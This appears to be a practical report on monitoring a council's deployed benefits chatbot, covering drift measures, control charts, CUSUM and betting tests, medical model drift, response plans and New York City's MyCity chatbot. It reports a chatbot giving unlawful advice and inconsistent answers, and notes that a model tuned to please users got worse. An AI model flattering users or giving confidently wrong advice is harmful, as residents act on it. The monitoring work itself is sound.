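An ordinary significance test has the opposite weakness, because in a huge sample it picks up trivial changes. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 bank customers among whom the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The change is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.15%, but few bankers would care about it. They also suggest a simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares for each group. The council's overlap is 35% + 30% + 20%, or 85%, which a manager can understand without knowing about logarithms. The overlap can also be calculated when people raise a topic that nobody raised before, whereas the index becomes infinite.

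Neither number measures whether the answers are worse. The same shift in topics can raise or lower the fault rate, depending on which topics the chatbot handles badly.

| Fault rate by topic | Council tax reduction | Housing benefit | Hardship payments | Overall, old shares | Overall, new shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot weak on hardship payments | 4% | 8% | 18% | 8% | 10.1% |
| Chatbot weak on council tax | 12% | 4% | 4% | 8% | 6.8% |

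The first row also helps explain a bad result. If the live fault rate rises from 8% to 14%, the new mix of topics accounts for about 2 of the 6 percentage points, and the rest must come from worse answers within topics.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a good warning system should ignore shifts that don't harm performance. The council should therefore treat a high index as a reason to mark more conversations, especially on the growing topic. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes a method that uses signs of drift to decide how many cases to check. Before marking more conversations, staff should check that the shift is real. If a new officer files every mention of debt under hardship payments, the index will rise even though residents are asking the same things as before.

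### Charting the fault rate

Suppose the chatbot's normal fault rate is 8% and officers mark 100 random conversations a week. The weekly count will vary by chance, and a control chart shows how much variation to expect. *P Chart*, a statistics guide from the University of Minnesota Morris, gives the usual upper limit, which is three standard deviations above the average:

limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.08 + 3 × √(0.08 × 0.92/100) = 16.1%

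The council investigates if officers find 17 or more faulty conversations in a week. If the true fault rate stays at 8%, this will happen by chance about once in eight years. But the chart is slow to detect a moderate increase. If the true rate rises to 14%, each week's count has only about a 23% chance of reaching 17. There is a 35% chance that four weeks will pass without an alarm, and a 12% chance that eight will.

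The chart is slow because it uses only one week's count at a time. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, combines counts from several weeks. Staff pick a reference value about halfway between the normal count and the count they want to detect, here 11. Each week they add the number of faults to a running total and subtract 11, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. A total of 8 or more triggers an alarm, a threshold chosen to keep false alarms rare.

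For example, if officers find 9, 13, 15 and 14 faults in successive weeks, the total is 0, 2, 6 and then 9, and the alarm sounds in the fourth week. None of these counts alone would have triggered the control chart.

| True fault rate | Average wait for an alarm, control chart | Average wait for an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (no change) | 8 years | 16 years |
| 12% | 11 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 14% | 4.3 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
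| 20% | 1.2 weeks | 1.4 weeks |

The CUSUM has fewer false alarms and detects small, lasting rises sooner, while the control chart detects a large jump slightly sooner. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, also reports that ordinary control charts detect large shifts quickly. A spreadsheet can run both methods on the same weekly count.

Both charts depend on an accurate baseline. If the council thinks the normal rate is 8% but it has always been 10%, the control chart has about a 66% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A baseline from 200 conversations could easily be off by that much, so the council should mark several hundred before it sets the limits.

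### False alarms from checking every week

The control chart's limit is three standard deviations because the risk of a false alarm builds up over repeated checks, though this may seem too cautious to a manager used to the 5% significance level. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeated on fresh data every week for a year, has a 93% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁵²). Lowering the chart's limit to two standard deviations would raise the chance of a false alarm within a year from about 12% to 77%, and staff would probably stop investigating alarms after the third false one.

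The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests, which gives about 0.1% for each of 52 weeks. That keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%, but it makes real changes harder to detect, and staff must know in advance how many tests they will run. Sequential methods remove that restriction. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes tests that are "anytime valid", meaning that the chance of a false alarm stays within the chosen limit no matter when the tester stops.

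One way to build such a test is to imagine a bet. An officer starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the fault rate is 8%, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Each faulty conversation multiplies the pot by 1.75 and each acceptable one by about 0.935. The alarm is set at £20. If the true rate is 8% or lower, the pot has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that level, even if the officer bets for years and checks the pot every day. With 9, 13, 15 and 14 faults in four successive weeks of 100 conversations, the pot ends each week at £0.33, £1.36, £19.47 and £149, and the alarm comes in the fourth week.

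This protection can delay detection. Ten normal weeks, with eight faults each, would shrink the pot to a tiny fraction of a penny, and it would then take another ten weeks at 14 faults to reach £20. The council could start a new £1 pot every quarter, but each would carry its own 5% risk of a false alarm. The CUSUM avoids this delay because its total can't fall below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

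### Medical risk scores that went out of date

The longest records of drift come from medicine, where researchers can compare predicted risks with what happened to patients. They check discrimination and calibration. Discrimination, measured by the AUROC, is how well a model ranks high-risk patients above low-risk ones. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the predicted event.

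EuroSCORE is a statistical model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of its predictions for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Patients had become older, which raised the predictions, while surgery and aftercare had probably improved. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so anyone who watched only that measure would have missed the problem. If a hospital had used the score to judge itself in the final period, a death rate of 5% would have looked better than expected, although it was nearly twice the average.

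Van Calster and colleagues report the same pattern for kidney injuries that patients develop in hospital. Researchers built several types of model from 2003 records of US Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The share of patients with kidney injuries fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all the models increasingly overestimated the risk, although their AUROCs stayed at around 0.75.

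A newer study, *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), tracked four AI systems in daily use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. The study measured calibration by its slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.7 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 5% would have an actual risk of about 11%, and those with a predicted risk of 90% would have an actual risk of about 82%.

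| System | Slope before launch | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later | AUROC before launch | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patients getting worse on the ward | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| B: sepsis | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| D: risk estimates from scans | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

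In systems A and B, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while the AUROC had hardly changed. System D fits this pattern less well because its AUROC also fell early. Four systems in one organisation are too few to show how common such declines are.

Some systems' performance changes little over time. A COVID-19 diagnostic tool kept an AUROC of about 0.70 for 19 weeks after launch, varying between 0.66 and 0.74, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026). *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found stable AUROCs over the years for models of kidney injury, sepsis and delirium. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to make the models less useful for decisions. A hospital therefore needs to ask whether a shift would change what staff do, for example by moving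 many patients across the alert threshold.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

Input drift can also happen within days. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the week of each health system's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

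| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain why a higher share of patients had alerts, but not why the total number of alerts rose by 43%. The extra alerts must have come from new patients or from patients who had got worse. The researchers did not check how many alerts were correct. Many may have been, since COVID-19 can make people severely ill. Even correct alerts were a burden on nurses, and hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after its nurses complained that there were too many.

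A stability index would have understated the change. If a hospital had calculated the index from two groups, patients with an alert and patients without one, it would have been about 0.1, on the border between no substantial change and a small one. For a service with limited staff, a simple count of alerts was a better warning.

### Warnings that need no outcomes

Counts like these are available immediately. Kopanitsa found that worse calibration was associated much more strongly with missing and late inputs than with changes in patients' age or other demographics. In the two systems that declined most, the software increasingly made predictions without recent vital signs or while blood results were still pending. Something else may have caused both the missing data and the decline. But a hospital can count blank fields every morning, whereas confirming a diagnosis in the outpatient system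 took two to eight weeks.

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses simple counts to monitor 17 radiology tools that its own staff built. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tools run more than 10,000 times a week and that the team plots each tool's weekly runs on a control chart. The counts for two tools fell to zero, revealing faults that accuracy tests on stored images would have missed. In one case, someone had renamed a type of brain scan, so the software that routes images no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the computer systems had cut off a tool that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, and the team retired it because a replacement already existed.

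An unexpected rise can be informative too. The count of radiologists' responses to another tool jumped because one new user was approving its results by mistake while working with a different tool, so the team improved its training materials. Mayo's account is useful partly because such accounts are rare. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) lists many technical methods for detecting drift in medical AI but few reports of monitoring in operation.

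The council could chart the number of conversations a day, the share in which the search finds no web page and the share that end after one message. Officers would read some conversations if any of these figures changed suddenly, though none of the figures measures whether the advice is right.

### Late and missing outcomes

Late outcomes make recent months look better than they are. Suppose 4 in every 100 benefit decisions eventually lead to an appeal, and half of the appeals arrive within a month. In early December, the November decisions will show a rate of 2%, while the March decisions will show 4%. A manager could wrongly conclude that decisions have improved since March. Months can be compared fairly by counting only the appeals that arrive within a fixed period, such as 30 days, after each decision.

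Other outcomes are never recorded. If the chatbot wrongly tells students that they cannot get help with council tax, they don't apply, so the council will have no refused claims or appeals from them. Finding such errors requires checking cases that nobody has questioned. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that software has cleared as normal without a radiologist, because staff report few faults with medical devices and waiting for reports is unlikely to be enough.

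### When acting on a prediction hides its errors

When people act on a system's predictions, they can change the outcomes that would have shown whether those predictions were right. Some hospitals predict which patients will have to return within 30 days, and staff may then arrange follow-up for those at highest risk, as *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes. If the follow-up prevents a patient's return, the prediction will appear wrong even though the patient would have returned without it.

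Each row of the table covers 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30%. All of them receive follow-up, which is assumed to prevent half of all returns.

| True risk without follow-up | Patients who return | How the prediction looks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (prediction correct) | 15 | Twice too high |
| 60% (prediction badly wrong) | 30 | Exactly right |

One solution is to check only patients who received no extra help. Most of them have low predicted risks, but *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can still work if the monitor compares those with similar predicted risks over time. This requires either that nothing beyond the prediction and other recorded details influences both who gets extra help and who falls ill, or that any such influence stays constant.

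Feng and colleagues built a CUSUM chart on this principle and tested it on past surgical records, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm for a fixed version of the model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version that the researchers kept retraining stayed well calibrated. The method becomes less effective as staff come to trust a model, because if they treat nearly everyone it flags, hardly any untreated high-risk patients remain to check.

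The same effect complicates Kopanitsa's results. Systems A and B, where calibration fell most, were the ones that prompted staff to act on patients who might be getting worse. Early treatment could have prevented some of the predicted events and made good predictions look too high. An alert could also have led doctors to move a patient to intensive care, which was the event system A predicted. The calibration figures alone cannot separate these effects from a real decline.

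### Complaints and ratings

Complaints can reveal a large or obvious fault quickly, as the Michigan nurses showed, but they are much worse at revealing a gradual decline. Suppose that 8% of the chatbot's 4,000 monthly conversations contain a fault, and that residents notice a quarter of these faults and complain about a tenth of those they notice. Suppose 1% of residents who got a correct answer complain anyway, perhaps because they dislike the rule.

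| Fault rate | Complaints about faults | Complaints about correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| 16% | 16 | 34 | 50 |

The number of faulty conversations has doubled, but the total has risen by only five, which is well within normal monthly variation. A more prominent complaints button could raise the total by more than that. Officers would learn more by sorting the complaints and counting only those about real faults, though even then they would have just 8 or 16 cases out of several hundred.

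Ratings have a more awkward bias, because people tend to like good news. A resident who is wrongly told that she qualifies for a payment will probably click the thumbs-up, and she may not discover the mistake for weeks. If the chatbot starts wrongly telling more people that they qualify, its ratings could rise. A supplier that adjusts the chatbot to please users could make it worse, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

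Reports from elsewhere are selective too. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so it can miss less newsworthy faults.

### Estimating the risk that a limit has been broken

Vadlamani and colleagues propose a single framework for these problems, which treats auditing as "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". An organisation first writes each property it cares about as a measurable limit, or constraint. It then keeps estimating, from noisy and incomplete evidence, the chance that the system has broken the limit, and intervenes when that chance becomes too high.

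The council could set a limit of 4% on serious faults in live conversations. If officers find serious faults in 9 of 200 randomly sampled conversations, the measured rate is 4.5%, which would fail a simple pass mark. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4% to 8.3%, so the true rate could be above or below the limit. If the council had no earlier evidence about the rate, there would be roughly a 70% chance that it is above 4%. The senior manager could decide in advance to investigate if this chance reaches 50%, and to withdraw the chatbot from some topics if it reaches 95%. Much lower thresholds would make sense for critical faults.

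Using this approach is more honest than treating 4.5% as exact, and it forces managers to decide how much risk they will accept. However, the proposal comes from a position paper that includes no trial on a deployed system. Its example methods deal mainly with fairness, where regulators have already written some numerical rules. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that safety is harder to specify, and that much research still relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it. They also leave open how to handle outcomes that arrive late or never, and how to separate a system's behaviour from that of its users. The 70% figure has the same weaknesses, since it is valid only if officers marked the answers correctly, the sample was random and the fault rate stayed the same while they collected it.

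## Setting the schedule and responding to a failed test

The council's tests protect residents only if staff run them on time and act on the results. Rao and colleagues list how often to test among the open questions in monitoring, and people at their workshops asked whether time, events or both should prompt a new test. One participant said it was unclear what the plan is when a monitor detects an anomaly, and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The schedule and response plan below for the benefits chatbot therefore rest on judgement.

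### What should trigger a test

The council needs to run regular tests because they find faults that nobody has reported. It also needs to test after events such as a new savings limit, which show staff straight away where to look.

| Trigger | What staff do | When |
|---|---|---|
| A working day passes | Ask five of the 30 urgent questions | Every morning |
| A week passes | Mark 100 random live conversations | Every week |
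| Three months pass | Rerun the 200 fixed questions | Every quarter |
| The supplier gives notice of a change | Test the old and new versions side by side | Before accepting the change |
| A benefit rule changes | Correct the web pages and question cards, then ask every question that depends on the rule | The day the rule takes effect |
| A resident complains of wrong advice | Ask the same question ten times, in several wordings | Within two working days |
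| A critical fault occurs, here or at another council with the same product | Restrict the chatbot, then test it | The same day |

Complaints belong in the table even though they are a poor measure of performance. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were cloud service failures, so the percentage may not apply to wrong advice about benefits, which is probably harder for software to detect.

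The gap between tests should depend on how much harm a fault could do in the meantime. Suppose an update makes the chatbot fail every urgent question, and it receives about 40 of these a month. If staff test urgent questions once a quarter, up to 120 people could get bad advice in an emergency before anyone notices. A weekly test would cut that to about nine people, and a daily test to one or two. The random sample can't replace these tests, because 100 live conversations include only about one urgent question. Staff can test five urgent questions each morning in 15 minutes, which covers all 30 every six working days. A fault that only makes answers too long can wait for the quarterly rerun.

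### What the routine costs

The weekly sample takes the most time. The earlier estimate of five hours a week allowed three minutes for marking each conversation. But live conversations have no question card, so an officer also has to look up the current rule and record any fault. At six minutes each, 100 conversations take ten hours, and a second officer spends another two hours marking 20 of them.

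| Work | Hours a year | Cost at £30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 live conversations a week, 20 of them marked twice | 624 | £18,720 |
| Five urgent questions every working morning | 62.5 | £1,875 |
| Quarterly rerun of 200 questions, with 50 saved answers | 50 | £1,500 |
| Tests of two supplier updates | 60 | £1,800 |
| Total | 796.5 | £23,895 |

This is about half of a full-time post, or 50p for each of the year's 48,000 conversations. Investigating alarms and complaints costs extra. A five-minute call to the phone line costs £2.50 in staff time, so testing uses up a fifth of the saving if every conversation replaces a call, and all of it if only one in five does, even before the council pays the software firm. The council should work this out before it buys a chatbot, because participants in the NIST workshops warned that organisations may avoid monitoring because of the cost.

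### What a small organisation can leave out

A debt charity whose chatbot has 300 conversations a month might have one adviser with two hours a week to spare. She can read 20 conversations in that time, or about 80 a month. That gives her a 98% chance of seeing a fault at least once if the fault affects one conversation in 20, but only a 55% chance if it affects one in 100.

She can do without an AI judge and control charts. She can also ask a colleague to mark five conversations a month instead of 20 a week. A test set of 40 questions may be enough if half of them are urgent. Charities that use the same product could also share a test set and divide the marking, as long as each adds questions about its own services.

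Organisations of any size need the other parts of the routine. The charity still has to test urgent questions, save the answers from launch, repeat the test after every supplier change and give people a way to reach a human. Someone also needs the authority to switch the chatbot off. If the charity cannot do all of this, it should limit the chatbot to suggesting web pages, or do without one.

Kim and colleagues have put their assurance materials online, including the chart of responsibilities. They designed the materials for specialists, but a charity could use the chart to record who does what at each stage, from deciding to buy a system to monitoring it.

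### From an alarm to a decision

After an alarm, staff should first check fresh cases, unless the fault is critical. Suppose officers find 17 faults in a week's 100 conversations, enough to set off the control chart. Chance may have contributed to the high count, so they mark another 100 conversations, which takes ten hours and costs £300. They could treat 13 or more faults as confirmation that the rate has risen. If the true rate is still 8%, the second sample has about a 6% chance of reaching 13. If the rate has doubled to 16%, the chance is about 83%. If they find fewer than 13, they keep monitoring, because this check would miss a doubled rate about one time in six.

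Next, staff look for the cause. They check their own marking, the council's web pages and the mix of questions before they send examples to the software firm.

Staff judge severity by how many people the fault has reached and how much it could harm each of them. If the chatbot has given one student in ten the wrong answer for three months, and 60 conversations a month concern students, about 18 people have received it. That is a small number, but each of them may have lost hundreds of pounds.

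| Response | When to use it | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Staff know the cause and can repair it quickly | The council updates the savings limit on its web page | The repair may spoil other answers |
| Restriction | The fault affects one subject | The chatbot gives students the phone number instead of an answer | A filter may miss a student who never uses the word |
| Return to an earlier version | The fault began with an update | The software firm restores last month's model | The AI company may have retired that model |
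| Human handling | Answers are unreliable but residents still need the service | Advisers take over questions that depend on circumstances | 800 conversations a month at five minutes each cost £2,000 |
| Withdrawal | A critical fault has no known cause, or repairs keep failing | The page shows the phone number and links to benefit rules | Residents lose help in the evening |

The council should decide before launch who may switch the chatbot off. It could allow the benefits manager, her deputy and whoever is on duty at weekends to do so, each acting alone. Only the senior manager accountable for the chatbot should be able to turn it back on, after seeing new test results. Switching off should be easier than switching on because a mistaken shutdown does little harm. One day without the chatbot sends about 130 conversations to the phone line or the web pages. Staff should rehearse the shutdown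 twice a year so that they can do it at weekends without the supplier's help.

After a repair, staff should test the chatbot with new questions on the same subject, because the firm may have fixed only the examples it saw. If the chatbot answers 20 new questions correctly, its fault rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 15%. If it answers 60 correctly, the rate could still be as high as about 5%. Staff should also rerun the old test set to see whether the repair has damaged anything else. They should count how often the chatbot now declines to answer, because one that refuses every question about students would give no wrong advice but wouldn't help them. Staff should replace any secret question they showed the firm while tracing the fault.

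### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, its public services portal. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024 the technology news outlet The Markup tested it with questions a landlord or shopkeeper might ask. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a republished copy of The Markup's investigation, reports that the chatbot said landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, restaurants could refuse cash and employers could take workers' tips. All three answers were wrong, although a narrow exception lets landlords refuse vouchers in small buildings where the owner's family lives.

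One reporter had once received the right answer about vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got a wrong answer. Even with only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate on that question starts at about 72%, so the error was not rare. The city could have confirmed the fault in a few minutes and stopped the chatbot from answering housing questions the same day.

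New York City kept the chatbot open and strengthened its warnings. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes a new notice telling visitors not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. A few days after the investigation appeared, the Associated Press tried its own questions, and the chatbot wrongly suggested that an employer could fire someone for complaining about sexual harassment (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, 2024).

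Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that some of the New York chatbot's answers were wrong but argued that developers improve new technology by letting users find problems. He was partly right, but a staged introduction would have exposed fewer people to wrong answers, and somebody has to act on the problems users find. The city left the chatbot open to everyone and relied on business owners to check its answers, though many had presumably come to it because they did not know the rules.

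The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would accept. In March 2025 it extended the chatbot to general city services. The New York City Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, then examined the chatbot for its *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published that December. When auditors asked where a restaurant could put its rubbish, the chatbot said it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It also failed to help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered once the auditors put the words in a more usual order. People who speak English as a second language may therefore have had more trouble with it. The city's own review looked at 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had not answered 23 of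 them.

The city and the auditors also disagreed about how to count.

| Measure | City's figure | Auditors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% of the questions recorded | 84.8% to 92.7% of the questions asked, August 2025 |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 71% of the 70 people who left a rating, July and August 2025 |

The choice of denominator can greatly change the accuracy rate. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions, the system records 920 of them and reviewers judge 880 answers accurate. The accuracy rate is 96% of the recorded questions but 88% of all those asked. Neither the city's feedback figure nor the auditors' is an error rate, because the city counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied and the auditors count only the few people who left one.

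The reporters' and auditors' tests do not provide an overall error rate either. The reporters chose their questions, and the Comptroller's office states that its results cannot be projected to the whole. The tests do show that serious faults existed in 2024 and that inconsistent answers remained in 2025. The city's weekly reports for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers, though the auditors found some by asking the same question twice.

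The auditors recommended structured attempts to make the chatbot fail. The agency replied that it already ran such tests and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. According to a summary by the New York City Comptroller (2025), the agency disagreed with every recommendation in the audit and chose to make no changes.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed closing it to save about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' work, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February, 22 months after the first published tests. Those tests influenced the decision, but only after an election and a budget shortfall.

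### Whom to tell about a fault

The council should tell the supplier first, within the 72 hours set in the contract, because the supplier may be able to stop the fault elsewhere. A useful report includes the question, the answer, the time, the model version, and whether the person used the website or another route. If the fault exposed personal data, the council may also have to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours.

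The people affected are harder to reach, because most residents use the chatbot without giving a name. The council can put a correction on the chatbot's page, ask the local students' union to share it, and treat late claims generously where the rules allow. It could also let residents leave an email address for corrections. New York City said on its chatbot's page that it would delete most data within 30 days. This protected privacy but would have made it hard to trace people who had received bad advice earlier. The Markup could not establish whether anyone had acted on the false answers.

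Duties to report to AI regulators depend on how the law defines an incident. Sidhu and colleagues explain that an incident is "serious" under the EU AI Act only if it causes actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The supplier of a high-risk system must report a death within 10 days, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and other serious incidents within 15 days. The European Commission's draft guidance says this duty starts in August 2026, but it was written before the digital omnibus, which has later dates for high-risk systems. On the draft reporting form, the supplier gives the likely cause and leaves the definite one to a later report, so it can report before it finishes its investigation.

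The EU definition leaves out near misses. If the morning test shows that the chatbot has stopped giving the emergency number, and staff switch the chatbot off before any resident asks for it, no harm has occurred. The council should still record the event, because the same fault could return on a day when nobody is testing. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

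Public databases accept a wider range of cases. The AI Incident Database takes reports from anyone, including reports of alleged harms and near misses. Its entry on MyCity, summarised on its *New York City small business owners* page, gives examples of the wrong answers and ends with the city's promise of improvements. Such entries can warn other cities, but they seldom establish a cause. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI databases lack the specialist investigators who produce aviation's detailed public records.

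### Proposals to report a flaw once

A flaw in a widely used model can affect hundreds of products, and the person who finds it may not know whom to tell. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres like those that already handle security holes in ordinary software. Testers would fill in a standard report, and companies or agencies would subscribe to the subjects that concern them. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models. The proposal also includes legal protection for testers who act in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on reporting systems in other fields, some of which accept confidential reports. American aviation also offers limited immunity from enforcement to encourage people to report safety problems voluntarily.

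In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a working reporting form after consulting 49 experts between June and August 2025. They had compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. The systems had between seven and 53 questions. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the person had accessed it, details that developers say they need.

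Their form has six required questions and up to 30 in all. The person reporting first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it, then sees only the questions that apply. They can download the result or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. The system does not store reports centrally, which reduces the risk that attackers will find a collection of unrepaired flaws. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws, but Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form does not replace reports that the law requires.

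Most of the council's faults would not need such a form, because only the council can correct them, as with an old savings limit on its website. But if the error persists after staff correct the page, and other councils see it too, a shared report could save each of them from investigating separately.

### Whether to publish the results

Publishing test results lets outsiders check how an organisation calculated them. New York's claim of 95% accuracy looked much weaker once auditors saw the number of questions it was based on. Other councils with the same chatbot can also learn which subjects to test, and residents can decide when to phone the council instead. A council that keeps its results private may find it easier to put off an expensive repair.

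There are reasonable objections to publication. It can help attackers, and it can mean the questions are no longer a fair test. Newspapers may also report the fault rate on deliberately hard questions as if it applied to every conversation. The most serious objection is that staff who expect bad headlines may write easier questions or mark more leniently. Participants in the NIST workshops also noted that organisations have little incentive to report incidents.

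The council can deal with most of these problems by separating the public results from its internal fault log. Officers would record faults and near misses in the log without fear of discipline for an honest mistake. Every quarter, on a date fixed in advance, the council would publish the number of conversations marked, the fault rate with its interval, the versions tested and the serious faults found, whatever the result. It would withhold the secret questions, residents' details and any security hole the supplier has not yet repaired. If a fault could still mislead residents, the council would put a warning on the chatbot's page the same day.
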